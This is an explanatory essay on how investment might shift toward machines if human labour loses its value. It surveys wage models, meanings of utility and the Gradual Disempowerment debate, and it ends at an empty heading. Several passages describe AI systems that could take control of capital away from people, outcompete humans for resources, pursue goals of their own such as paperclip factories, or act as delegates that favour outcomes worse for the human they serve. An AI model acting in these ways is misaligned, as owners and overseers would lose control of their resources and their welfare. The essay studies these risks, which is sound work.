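# Capital allocation between machines and people after human labour loses its value

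## The argument and the economics it rests on

Capital allocation is how firms, investors and governments decide what to build and fund. Most of those decisions now lead, directly or indirectly, to something a person buys. Some economists and AI researchers argue that if AI systems and robots did almost all work for less than it costs a person to live, investors would put more money into machines that supply other machines and less into goods for people. Others reply that people would still own the machines and decide what the machines make.

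A factory owner with $10 million and room for one new production line could make packaged meals for a town where hardly anyone earns a wage any more, or joints for mining robots. The townspeople are as hungry as ever but have little to spend, so the meals would bring in a profit of, say, $200,000 a year. The joints would bring in $1.2 million, because the mining company needs them and has the money to buy them. The owner can choose the joints without disliking anybody. What happens to people if nearly every owner faces the same choice?

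### How wages link producing to buying

Capital, in this debate, means the equipment used in production, such as factories, vehicles, data centres and robots. In everyday speech, it also means the money that buys such things. Readers confuse the two often enough that Rudolf Laine added a note about it to his essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever a human mind can do). Investment is spending that adds to the stock of capital, and consumption is what households spend on things for themselves. In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, the blogger Ralph Mao starts from the textbook formula for gross domestic product (GDP), which adds together household consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. A dollar's worth of robots counts the same as a dollar's worth of meals, so GDP can grow while people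 eat less.

The return on capital is the yearly income from an investment as a percentage of the sum invested, which here is 2% for the meals and 12% for the joints. Investors move money towards the higher return, and this closes the gap. More joints on the market lower the price of joints, and a shortage of meals raises the price of meals for those who can still pay. Investors stop moving money when another dollar would earn the same in either business. Food production therefore shrinks until it fits people's purchasing power, which is the money they can spend, whatever its source. It does not fall to zero while anyone can pay enough for a meal, but the hunger of people with no money does not affect where the owner invests.

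Wages depend on the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more hour of work yields. An employer goes on hiring as long as another hour brings in more than it costs, so in a competitive market the hourly wage settles at the marginal product. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a standard formula for output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

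Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is a × Y/L. Multiplying this wage by hours worked gives total wages of a × Y, so the exponent a is also the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. If a is 0.6, workers get 60% of output.

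If AI systems do nine hours of equally good work for every human hour, L becomes ten times larger. With other capital unchanged and b at 0.4, output rises from 100 to about 398, but the hourly wage drops by 60% and people's total pay falls from 60 to 24. This is an absolute loss, because people get less than they had. The other 374 goes to the owners of the AI systems and the rest of the capital. If the other capital also grows tenfold, output reaches 1,000, the wage returns to its old level, and people again earn 60. Their pay buys what it did before, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 6%, which is a relative loss.

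Until now, capital could not accumulate in this way without people to work it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell points out that if capital is nearly useless without labour, its marginal product falls quickly as it accumulates. He compares capital and labour to hammers and hands. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful, so rich people who accumulate capital push their own returns down and wages up. A robot supplies both the hammer and the hands. If capital can replace labour, accumulation no longer lowers returns in the same way, and investors have less reason to stop.

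*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the present US economy. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and the labour share has stayed around 60% for over a century. People sell their work to firms and spend most of the proceeds on what firms make. In the paper's example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee mostly because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it mainly because he or she does useful work too.

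Both figures are less steady than that account suggests. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024, but about 60% through most of the 1960s and 48.4% in 1944, when the government was buying weapons on an enormous scale. An economy can evidently produce a great deal while less than half its output goes to households, although in 1944 a human government placed the orders. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The series covers business output, so the level is not comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, but a record low fits poorly with their account of a stable share.

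Even if workers spent every dollar of a 60% share, they could not account for consumer spending of nearly 70%. At least a tenth of that spending must come from other sources, such as dividends, rents, pensions, public benefits and borrowing. Consumer spending ran at $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), so more than $2 trillion of it comes from sources other than current wages. Anyone making this argument has to show that income from these sources would not grow enough to replace lost wages.

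### The premises and where they lead

Set out in full, the argument has five premises. Only its strongest version needs the fifth.

1. Human labour earns next to nothing. AI systems and robots do nearly all work so cheaply that hardly anyone can live on a wage.
2. Production can continue without human customers. Firms can go on making and selling things at a profit when most of their buyers are other firms that run on machines.
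3. Investors seeking returns favour AI and robots. They put their money, including the profits from earlier investment, into machines and into what machines use.
4. Other income does not make up for people's lost wages. Dividends, rents, public payments and gifts either stay too small or reach too few.
5. Capital stops answering to human owners. AI systems decide how to use it, and no human can in practice reclaim it.

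A further step concerns prices: firms that run on machines outbid people for scarce inputs such as land, energy and raw materials.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are enough to establish relative loss. Wages dwindle while production continues, and investors put the proceeds into more machines, so a falling share of output reaches people as goods. People may legally own all of that output and may live better than before. They would reverse the trend if they spent their profits on themselves, so premise 3 has to cover reinvested profits as well as new money.

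Ownership can also cause relative loss. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AI systems own capital, respect human property, and accumulate alongside people. The acceleration in growth goes to the AI-owned part, and the human share of physical capital tends to zero. Suppose people and AI systems started with equal amounts of capital, and human-owned capital grew by 3% a year while AI-owned capital grew by 20%. After thirty years, people would own 2.4 times as much as at the start, but only about 1% of the total. AI ownership of capital therefore does not by itself make people poorer in absolute terms.

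For people without capital, absolute loss follows from premises 1 and 4. Someone with no wage, no shares and no public payment cannot buy the packaged meals, however well the factory does. Premise 2 removes a possible remedy. If firms needed these customers, falling sales would hurt the owners too, and the owners would have a reason to support restoring their customers' incomes. If robots cut the price of a meal faster than incomes fall, a very small income could still be enough. The further step rules this out, because a meal takes land and energy however little labour goes into it.

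Everyone loses in absolute terms only if all five premises and the further step hold. The factory owner in the example can still eat, because people who own productive capital and can direct it can have it make food, and a 12% return on robot joints only makes them richer. Under premise 5, people lose the power to direct that capital. Even then, they would keep any land and savings they held outside the machines' control, and could live on these unless they lost them to rising prices or force.

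### The fullest published statement

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the longest version of the argument in its chapter on the economy. The paper, which also covers culture and the state, argues that institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without people's work. Once that dependence ends, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI system seizes power.

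The chapter begins by contrasting AI with earlier inventions, which made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sums to do and why, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. If AI labour replaces human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers and, "without unprecedented changes in redistribution", household buying power declines too. That qualification restates premise 4. The chapter adds that AI systems may also come to make more spending decisions, such as whom a firm hires, what it invests in, which suppliers it uses and which products a shopper sees. People could therefore lose influence over money that is still theirs.

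Several pressures would drive the change. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that delegate to AI. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Scale bears most directly on capital allocation. Human experts take years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, run it without rest and retrain it quickly. Investors therefore have strong incentives to put capital into AI-driven firms, which can grow faster than firms that depend on people.

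This supports only half of premise 3. It gives investors a reason to prefer companies staffed by AI systems over companies staffed by people, but it does not show that those companies will sell to machines. A food producer with no employees scales just as well as a maker of robot joints, and if people have money it may be the better investment. Premises 4 and 5 must therefore explain why the buyers with money are machines, or firms that run on them.

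Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people keep considerable wealth through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, while labour's share of income falls towards zero and AI systems command more of the economy's resources. Growth looks healthy throughout, but by the end almost all activity might serve AI operations, such as huge computing centres working on goals that mean nothing to people. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains that human life depends on might not be maintained because other uses pay better. Financial markets might also become too fast and complex for people to take part in. Entertainment could be abundant while anything that uses a lot of physical resources is hard to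 afford.

These terms correspond to relative and absolute loss, but the authors mostly treat humanity as a single party that either keeps its purchasing power or loses it. Neither term is a good description of a world in which a few thousand shareholders live in luxury and everyone else goes without.

### Supporters and critics

The idea is older than the paper. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander sketched a closed loop of robot-run companies, though he had doubts about whether one could arise. Mao argues directly that human consumption is not essential to an economy and that AI companies could end up trading mainly with one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which imagines ways humanity might die out, includes a world where robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and stock markets follow industries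 in which robots serve robots. These robots are legal persons with their own earnings, so the scenario assumes premise 5 from the start. Laine makes a more political argument, that society has less incentive to care about people once AI can replace labour.

Most critics dispute premises 4 and 5. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2011), expected wages to fall to subsistence while people lived well on their land, capital and robots. In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), Robert Murphy replied to Alexander that robots cannot multiply without human approval if humans own the raw materials. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages would end, but expects the income to go to a small group of human owners and finds little in the paper to explain why AI systems would come to own capital at all. Others dispute premise 1. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury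 in the long run?*, also by Trammell, discusses the objection that some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that buyers value them partly because a person provides them. Concert audiences, for example, pay partly for human performers.

Kulveit returned to the subject in February 2026. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists' models, which usually assume that only humans consume and that profit is a means to that consumption. Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too.

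## What economic utility means

Whether an AI system's spending counts as consumption depends on whose benefit an economy exists for. Economists traditionally call this benefit "utility", but the word has gained other meanings. Someone who predicts that people will have "no economic utility" may mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the others: people will get no satisfaction from what firms make, their work will add nothing to output, they will have no money to spend, or they will own nothing.

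Confusing the two meanings of "economic utility" makes the following argument seem stronger than it is. People will soon have no economic utility, and firms make things only for customers who have economic utility, so firms will make nothing for people. The first premise is plausible if the term refers to people's work, and the second is plausible if it refers to customers' money. Neither meaning makes both premises plausible without further argument.

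### Satisfaction and ranked preference

The oldest meaning comes from moral philosophy. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", or to prevent pain, for the party whose interest is being considered. A blanket has utility because it keeps somebody warm. The party can be a person or a community. Bentham took a community's interest to be only the sum of its members' interests.

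William Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), took this definition into economics, on condition that each person is the only judge of what is useful to them. He insisted that utility is a relation between a thing and somebody's wants, not a quality inside the thing, so fruit that nobody gathers for lack of consumers has no utility. He also separated total utility from the "final degree of utility", the gain from one more small portion, written du/dx, where u is the total satisfaction a person gets from a quantity x. One pound of bread a day keeps a person from starving, a second allows some comfort, and a third is nearly superfluous. With invented scores of 100, 20 and 2 for the three pounds, total utility is 122 but the final degree is only 2. Someone who already has two pounds will therefore pay little for a third, even though bread keeps that person alive.

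Later economists stopped treating utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. If a woman prefers a meal to a concert and a concert to a robot joint, the scores 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences just as well as 900, 5 and 4. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to drop measured utility altogether, though they still thought of a ranking as something in a person's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone. His proposal became the method of revealed preference. Da Silva and Bonini's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (2026) explains that this method infers what people prefer from what they choose. A customer who could afford either of two baskets of goods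 and takes one has revealed a preference for it.

A person's ranking of preferences doesn't show how much more they need something than someone else does. Bentham could add up pleasures, so he could say that a starving man's only meal does more good than a rich man's fifth. An economist who has only the two men's rankings can't make that comparison.

### Marginal product, purchasing power and ownership

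Usefulness in production differs from satisfaction, although the mathematics looks the same. Jevons wrote du/dx for the satisfaction from a little more bread, while the marginal product of labour, dY/dL, is the output from a little more work. Both tend to fall as bread or labour becomes more abundant. Jevons observed that we cannot live without water, yet we ordinarily set no value on it because we have so much that another cupful hardly matters. Human labour could lose its value in the same way under premise 1. In the earlier example, AI labour cut the hourly wage even though each person still worked as well as before.

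In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, Adam Smith distinguished wanting a product from having the money to buy it. A very poor man might like a coach and six horses, and in some sense has a demand for them, but no one will ever bring a coach to market for him. Smith called this "absolute demand". "Effectual demand" comes from people who will pay enough to cover the rent, wages and profit that go into the product, and sellers adjust the quantity they bring to market to effectual demand alone. The hungry townspeople in the factory example have a large absolute demand for packaged meals but very little effectual demand.

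An owner has the right to use an asset, take the income from it and sell it. Since the work of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in the 1980s, many economists have defined the owner as whoever may decide how an asset is used where no contract settles it. Income and control can go to different parties. For example, a trust can pay a child the income from a block of flats while a trustee decides whether to repair, let or sell them. So the AI-held capital described in premise 5 may still be registered in a person's name.

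Some people lack just one of these. A well-paid engineer who rents her flat and spends all she earns owns almost nothing. A farmer who lives off his own land and sells none of the crop has almost no purchasing power, and a shareholder who has never worked has no marginal product. Satisfaction is the hardest to lose on its own, but severe depression can remove nearly all capacity for pleasure while leaving the job, the salary and the house. Someone in that state still chooses one thing over another, so by Samuelson's standard they have utility like anyone else, but by Bentham's their money may buy very little of it.

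### Harder cases

| Case | Satisfaction | Marginal product | Purchasing power | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant on a state pension | Yes | None | Yes | Little |
| Heir who never worked | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Yes | None yet | Through parents | Rarely |
| Enslaved worker | Yes | High | None | None |
| Working horse, 1900 | Yes | High | None | None |
| Working horse, 1950 | Yes | Almost none | None | None |
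| Pet | Yes | None | Through its keeper | None |
| Robot with no owner | Unknown | High | If it controls an account | None in law |

Supermarkets stock food for pensioners and heirs, whatever an hour of their work would add to output, because the government pays pensioners and heirs have income from a portfolio. Children and pets have no money, but firms invest a good deal in toys and cat food because people with purchasing power care about them. Their wants affect the market through those people's preferences, so their position is comfortable only while those people continue to care.

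The enslaved worker is in the opposite situation. According to Econlib's summary of the research that followed a 1958 paper by the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer on slavery in the American South, an owner's income was the enslaved person's output minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management. Buyers bid prices up to the present value of that expected income, and owners earned an average of 8 to 10% a year. Enslaved people's productive capacity thus had a fairly exact market price, but all of the money went to others, because a high marginal product gives workers purchasing power only if the law lets them keep what they earn.

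Writers on AI often compare people to horses. A horse in 1950 could pull as hard as a horse in 1900, but tractors and lorries had taken over most of the work, and its marginal product had collapsed, as people's would under premise 1. Horses had no wages, property or votes to fall back on, whereas people who lost their marginal product would start out with pensions, shares, houses and votes. The comparison assumes premise 4 instead of supporting it. It fits much better for the many people who have none of those things.

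Suppose a company that owns a mining robot goes out of business, but the robot keeps digging, sells its ore online and pays for repairs from an account that only it can operate. A court might award the ore to the company's creditors. Until it does, the robot has purchasing power in practice, and the repair shop has no reason to refuse its money.

### Mill on people who produce nothing

John Stuart Mill would have called the pensioner an unproductive consumer, his term in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) for anyone who contributes nothing to production, even indirectly. He saw no stigma in the word "unproductive", because he thought production was not the sole end of human existence.

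Mill's distinction also divides a single person's consumption into productive and unproductive parts. Productive consumption maintains or increases a society's power to produce, so it includes the food that keeps a ploughman fit to plough, the training of apprentices and the rearing of future workers. The ploughman's champagne is unproductive, because something much cheaper would keep him just as fit. If someone produces nothing, everything that person consumes is unproductive. Mill accepted that saving a friend's life is therefore not productive labour unless the friend produces more than he consumes.

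He then imagined a country in which half the productive workers supply productive consumption and the other half supply everything else. If the second half stops work for a year and the parish feeds them, the country lives on bare necessities but can produce as much as ever the year after. If the first half stops, the country is ruined. The first half includes the people who grow the workers' food. Under premise 1, machines do the work and don't need food, so everyone growing food for people would belong to the second half, which can stop without harming later production.

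That lends some support to premise 2. Production in a machine economy would not physically depend on feeding anybody. But this leaves open whether firms could find paying buyers, which is a question about money.

Mill thought it would be "a great error" to regret how much a rich country spends on unproductive consumption. He reasoned that whatever is left after upkeep provides for every want beyond staying alive, so the larger it is the better. He wrote in a note that a human being's skills may count as wealth, but the human being is "the purpose for which wealth exists". By that standard, an economy gains nothing worth having if its machines productively consume everything it produces.

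He did object to the "prodigious inequality" of the surplus's distribution, and to the large share that went to people who gave no equivalent service in return. If human labour were worth nothing, hardly anybody could give an equivalent service, so his successors would have to extend the second complaint to almost everyone or drop it. By that standard, an idle shareholder has no better claim to the surplus than a pensioner.

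### Final use and intermediate use

National accountants sort goods by how buyers use them. Flour is in intermediate use when a bakery buys it, because the bakery uses it up making bread, and in final use when a family buys it. GDP counts only final uses, because the price of a loaf already includes the price of the flour, and adding both would count the flour twice.

Investment is a final use in these accounts. A baker's oven lasts for years and is not used up in making bread, so statisticians count its purchase in full. They would treat a robot the same way, and count the electricity that runs it as an intermediate input. If an economy of 100 robots and no people builds 30 robots in a year, 10 of them to replace worn-out ones, its GDP under ordinary accounting rules is 30 robots. If this pattern continues, the economy grows by 20% a year.

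In debates about AI, "final use" normally has the narrower meaning of what somebody wants for its own sake. A robot that exists to build robots is intermediate by this definition, however statisticians classify it. Classical economists assumed that every chain of production ends in a person. James Mill wrote in *Elements of Political Economy* that "No man produces for the sake of producing, and nothing farther", and Jevons agreed that people work to produce only in order to consume. Both were describing human motives and did not have to consider a firm whose managers might have other motives, or none.

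In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes debated a reader in the comments under a post about how an economics education misleads people about AGI. Byrnes had compared a growing number of AI systems to a growing human population, which both produces more and buys more. The reader objected that humans are capable of final consumption, meaning that they want some things for reasons other than making more money later, and asked how an AI could do that.

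Byrnes replied that what people happen to want is incidental. Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year into a rocket company, and the economy would not collapse if everybody spent their spare money on rockets instead of films. AI systems may have no interest in films, but they could have the goal of curing cancer or, if their training went wrong, of building paperclip factories across the galaxy, and they would buy what they needed for it. The reader answered that the intention behind the spending matters, not the type of goods. People who spend their own money on rockets without expecting a return do no harm to the economy, but if every company on the stock market put all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to write down their claims and the economy would collapse. AI spending would differ in kind only if the AI's preferences were independent of its owners'; otherwise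 its profits and losses would be theirs.

Byrnes thought the rest was an accounting convention. Where slavery was legal, statisticians presumably classed food for slaves as an intermediate good, like petrol for a tractor. If a system with a different legal name but the same working arrangements replaced slavery, the food would count as final consumption, and GDP would jump overnight without any real change.

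Byrnes is right about the arithmetic. Suppose a farmer grows $200 worth of food and sells it to a plantation, where enslaved workers eat it and grow $1,000 worth of cotton. If the food counts as an input, GDP is $1,000. If the plantation instead pays the workers $200 in wages and they buy the same food, GDP is $1,200, which is 20% higher even though the workers eat the same amount. Actual practice was probably messier. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) describes the economic historian Jeffrey Hummel's criticisms of the standard estimates of Southern income, including weaknesses in how they value subsistence goods given to slaves. That suggests the estimates assigned the food a value of its own instead of treating it only as an input, like fuel.

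But Byrnes's example holds fixed what the reader was asking about, which is who decides what the workers get. The same person decides under both systems, so the workers get the same food. Real emancipation changed who decided, so freed workers could buy schoolbooks, or work fewer hours and grow less cotton. Southern crop yields did drop as farms adapted to free labour. Although relabelling the food makes no physical difference, changing whose wants direct production can alter almost everything an economy makes.

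The reader also overstated what the example of the rocket-building companies shows. It shows that an economy can disappoint its owners, but not that it needs final consumption to run. Share and bond prices fall in the example because investors wanted profits and will not get them. Investors who wanted the rockets themselves would have no reason to write down their investments. Byrnes agreed that people should care a great deal whether AI systems are working towards cancer cures or paperclip factories.

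### Whether an AI system can have utility

Elija Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, offers a way to keep track of whose wants count. A well-known theorem holds that competitive markets, under ideal conditions, reach Pareto efficiency, an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. To apply the theorem, economists must specify whose gains and losses matter, and until now they have counted only people's.

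Perrier sorts AI systems into four categories. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses on behalf of a principal, usually a human, and whatever it uses counts as the principal's use. An agent has welfare that counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject has welfare that counts because it may be conscious or able to suffer. An AI system can have great market power without having welfare that counts.

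Suppose an AI system uses four of an economy's ten units of electricity for a project that no human wants. If the system is a tool, giving those four units to people would help them and hurt no one, so the original allocation was wasteful. If it is an agent, the transfer would make it worse off, so the same allocation may have been efficient.

Delegates can also favour outcomes that are worse for their principals. Perrier defines the divergence as D = U − W, where U is the delegate's score for an outcome and W is the principal's welfare from it, on a common scale. Suppose a saver would get 10 units of welfare from a dividend and 4 from a company's expansion, while the AI system that manages the saver's fund scores them 6 and 9. It will choose expansion, which leaves the saver 6 units worse off than the dividend would. If it hands the decision to another AI system, which hands it to a third,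 the total divergence is the sum of the gaps at each step. The accounts would still record the spending as the saver's.

Whether an AI system gets any utility of its own depends on the definition of utility. By Bentham's definition, it would have to be capable of pleasure, pain or some other kind of benefit. No one has a test that could settle whether it is, and Perrier does not claim that any current system is conscious. Samuelson's definition requires only choices, so by that definition a purchasing program that reliably picks one supplier over another has preferences, and so does a chess program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have continued to treat preferences as mental, though philosophers still dispute whether this notion of preference is the everyday one or a technical one. If preferences are mental, saying that the chess program "prefers" a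 move may only be a convenient way to describe what it does.

Some AI systems might not even choose consistently. In a companion paper on a related theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Perrier considers systems that hold several preference-like structures at once, switch between them according to context, and rewrite or duplicate themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how inconsistent preferences can lose money with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each improvement. After three trades with a dealer, the collector has the original stamp again and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat this as often as he likes. An AI buyer with such preferences would lose its money to others, but until the money ran out, its orders would still move real goods.

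For the allocation of capital, it is enough that a system behaves as if it had preferences and has money or control to back them. A steel mill fills an order from an automated mining company because the company pays, and the mill earns the same income whether or not anything at the company is pleased. The economist Anton Korinek has accordingly modelled humans and machines as the same kind of economic entity. Whether machines have experiences matters when we judge the outcome. If they feel nothing, their gains do not offset what people lose. If some of them do feel, anyone who follows Bentham has to count them too, which makes the judgement much harder.

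### Theories of value after human labour

Some recent writers think economics will need a new account of value, or a stricter reading of an old one. Human labour is central to how *Capital* and *The Wealth of Nations* explain what things are worth, an idea known as the labour theory of value. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI systems that produce without people would refute this theory.

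Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, keeps the theory and works out what would follow. Song assumes that only living workers create new value, while machines merely pass on value that they already contain. Let L be the number of tasks in the economy and α the share of them that AI performs. Each task that a person performs creates value φ and earns a wage w. The surplus over wages is (φ − w)(1 − α)L, and the profit rate is this surplus divided by all the capital that owners have put in:

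profit rate = (φ − w)(1 − α)L / [c₀ + mαL + w(1 − α)L]

Here c₀ is existing equipment and m is the cost of having AI take over one task. With 100 tasks, φ = 2, w = 1, c₀ = 100 and m = 0.5, the profit rate is 50% before AI takes over any tasks. It falls to about 29% when AI does half the tasks, about 6% when it does 90% of them, and zero when it does them all. New kinds of human work could halt the decline if they appeared quickly enough.

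If investors faced returns like these, premise 3 would fail, because they would have no reason to keep building robots. But the result comes from the assumption that machines create no value, whereas investors measure returns in money. The factory owner's profit on robot joints can buy land, energy or dinner whether or not any of this involves human labour. Fierce competition could push such returns down, but that would be a different mechanism, and it would apply equally to firms full of human workers. Song presents full automation as a limiting case of a strict theory of value, and it is safest to treat it only as that.

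*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes Flourishing Value Theory, which defines the value of a product, firm or policy as the difference it makes to people's lasting ability to live well, with attention to who gains and within ecological limits. Care, friendship and parenting keep their value when nobody pays for them, and Ruan considers it a mistake to measure human worth by the demand for human labour. Ruan also rejects satisfied preferences as a measure of value, because AI systems can help create the wants they then satisfy. Under this theory, some losses cannot be compensated, so more convenient entertainment does not make up for a community's ruined health.

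By this measure, the meals for the town might be worth far more than the joints, but the factory owner would still earn six times as much from the joints. Ruan keeps prices and profits as partial signals and hopes that governments, firms and investors will adopt the wider measure. We could use the measure to see that capital is going to the wrong place, but it won't redirect any capital unless they adopt it and then tax, subsidise or buy accordingly.

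### From marginal product to purchasing power

If we leave aside borrowing and the sale of assets, the money that a person has to spend in a year is

M = wH + rK + T

where w is the hourly wage, H is hours worked, r is the return on capital, K is the capital the person owns, and T is pensions, benefits and gifts received, minus taxes. Premise 1 says that wH falls to almost nothing. It does not mention the other terms.

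Suppose two people each earn $40,000 in wages. One also owns $1 million in shares that return 5%, for a total income of $90,000, while the other owns nothing. If wages then disappear and the return on capital rises to 10%, the shareholder has an income of $100,000 and the other has none. If the government takes a fifth of the shareholder's income and gives it to the other, they have $80,000 and $20,000. The marginal product of each person's labour is zero both before and after the transfer, so it cannot determine how much each can buy.

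The argument from "people will produce nothing that others will pay for" to "firms will stop making things for people" therefore needs premise 4, that rK and T would stay small or reach too few people. Premise 1 makes this need more pressing, because wages are the largest part of income for most working-age households and nearly all of it for many. How much rK and T would have to grow depends on how far wages would fall.

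## Whether human labour could lose all its market value

An hour of human work might one day earn nothing. It might instead earn $2 when food and rent cost $10 for every hour worked, or $40 in an economy so large that wages make up only 0.1% of all income. People who say that human labour will become worthless usually mean that it will earn nothing. Premise 1 would also be true at $2 an hour, because nobody could live on that wage. It would be false at $40, even though labour's share of income would be almost zero. A shrinking labour share is therefore weak evidence that people won't be able to live on their pay.

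### The wage ceiling

If a machine does an hour's work for 50 cents, employers will eventually pay a person no more than 50 cents for the same work, though some may take years to switch. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists several causes of delay: firms have to build the robots, some skills exist only in workers' heads, customers distrust machines, and the law reserves some jobs for people. Korinek expects all of these to weaken with time.

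In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors became scarce enough to earn more. Machines remove this limit because they can keep working for the price of their electricity and repairs. Matthew Barnett, who made this point for Epoch AI in January 2025, guessed a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

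The cost of having a machine do a job limits what a person can earn for it, but that limit could be high. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do an hour of skilled work, it would be far more valuable than it is now, and power companies would charge accordingly. We therefore cannot infer the future cost of an hour of robot work from today's electricity price. That cost depends on how quickly machine work loses value as machines multiply, which economists model in different ways.

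### Wages tied to the price of computing

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. For people who do the same work as AI, the wage settles at

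wage = A × α

where α is the computing needed to replace an hour of the person's work and A is the output that one unit of computing yields. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes 10 units, and each unit could earn $4 elsewhere, the accountant earns $40. People who do supplementary work that firms leave to humans earn less than this formula gives, because firms would automate the work if it cost more.

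A hundred such accountants are worth 1,000 units of computing. If machines supply another 1,000 units, wages make up half of all income. If machines supply a million, each accountant still earns $40, but wages make up only 0.1% of income. By the estimates Restrepo uses, a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and all the world's computers perform 10²¹, so eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. He cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ for computers, which would reduce wages' share of income to almost zero.

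Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. In a competitive economy, total output could not rise if some workers moved to a valley without AI and produced as they used to. What they made in the valley therefore could not exceed what they had been adding outside it. Their wages outside equal what they added, so those wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

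The proof covers workers as a group, so some of them can still lose. A worker with a scarce skill earns a premium until AI can do the last of his tasks, and then his pay drops to A × α. The drop is gradual if computing is the limiting factor, but immediate if computing is plentiful and a new algorithm makes the task possible.

Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the valley needs something else that is scarce, such as land. Combined income from wages and land would still rise, but landowners could gain more than the total increase, leaving workers who own no land with less than before.

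### A rise followed by a collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model output as the result of many tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another. Machines can do a share Φ of them, and people must do the rest. One of their simulations has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks that depend heavily on one another. If we set the level of technology to 1, the wage while labour is scarce is

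wage = [(1 − Φ) × Y]⁵

where Y is output. Automation raises Y but shrinks 1 − Φ, the share of tasks that only people can do. The model gives these values:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, machines do the easy tasks and the tasks left to people limit output, so human labour is valuable. Later, the whole workforce crowds into the few remaining tasks. When these are too few to employ everyone, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and wages fall to what a machine would cost for the same work. The wage falls by about 85% from its peak, with most of the fall happening as the automated share of tasks rises from 85% to 91%. After decades of rising wages, workers would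 have little warning of this fall.

The collapse is consistent with Restrepo, who compares the final wage with wages in an economy that has no computing. By that comparison Korinek and Suh's workers also lose nothing, because their wage ends where it started, at 1.0. People today would instead compare it with what they earn now, which already includes the gains from a great deal of machinery. When Korinek and Suh choose values to match a labour share of 66%, their formulas give a wage of about 1.40 at the start and 0.50 after full automation, so a salary of $60,000 would become about $21,000. A person could still live on that at present prices, so even this severe loss does not establish premise 1.

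The final wage of 0.50 is also doubtful. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of it misguided, because facts about the present economy don't determine what an hour of work will be worth once machines can fully replace it. Other ways of extending the same formula fit today's economy equally well but give quite different wages.

### What would push wages below the cost of living

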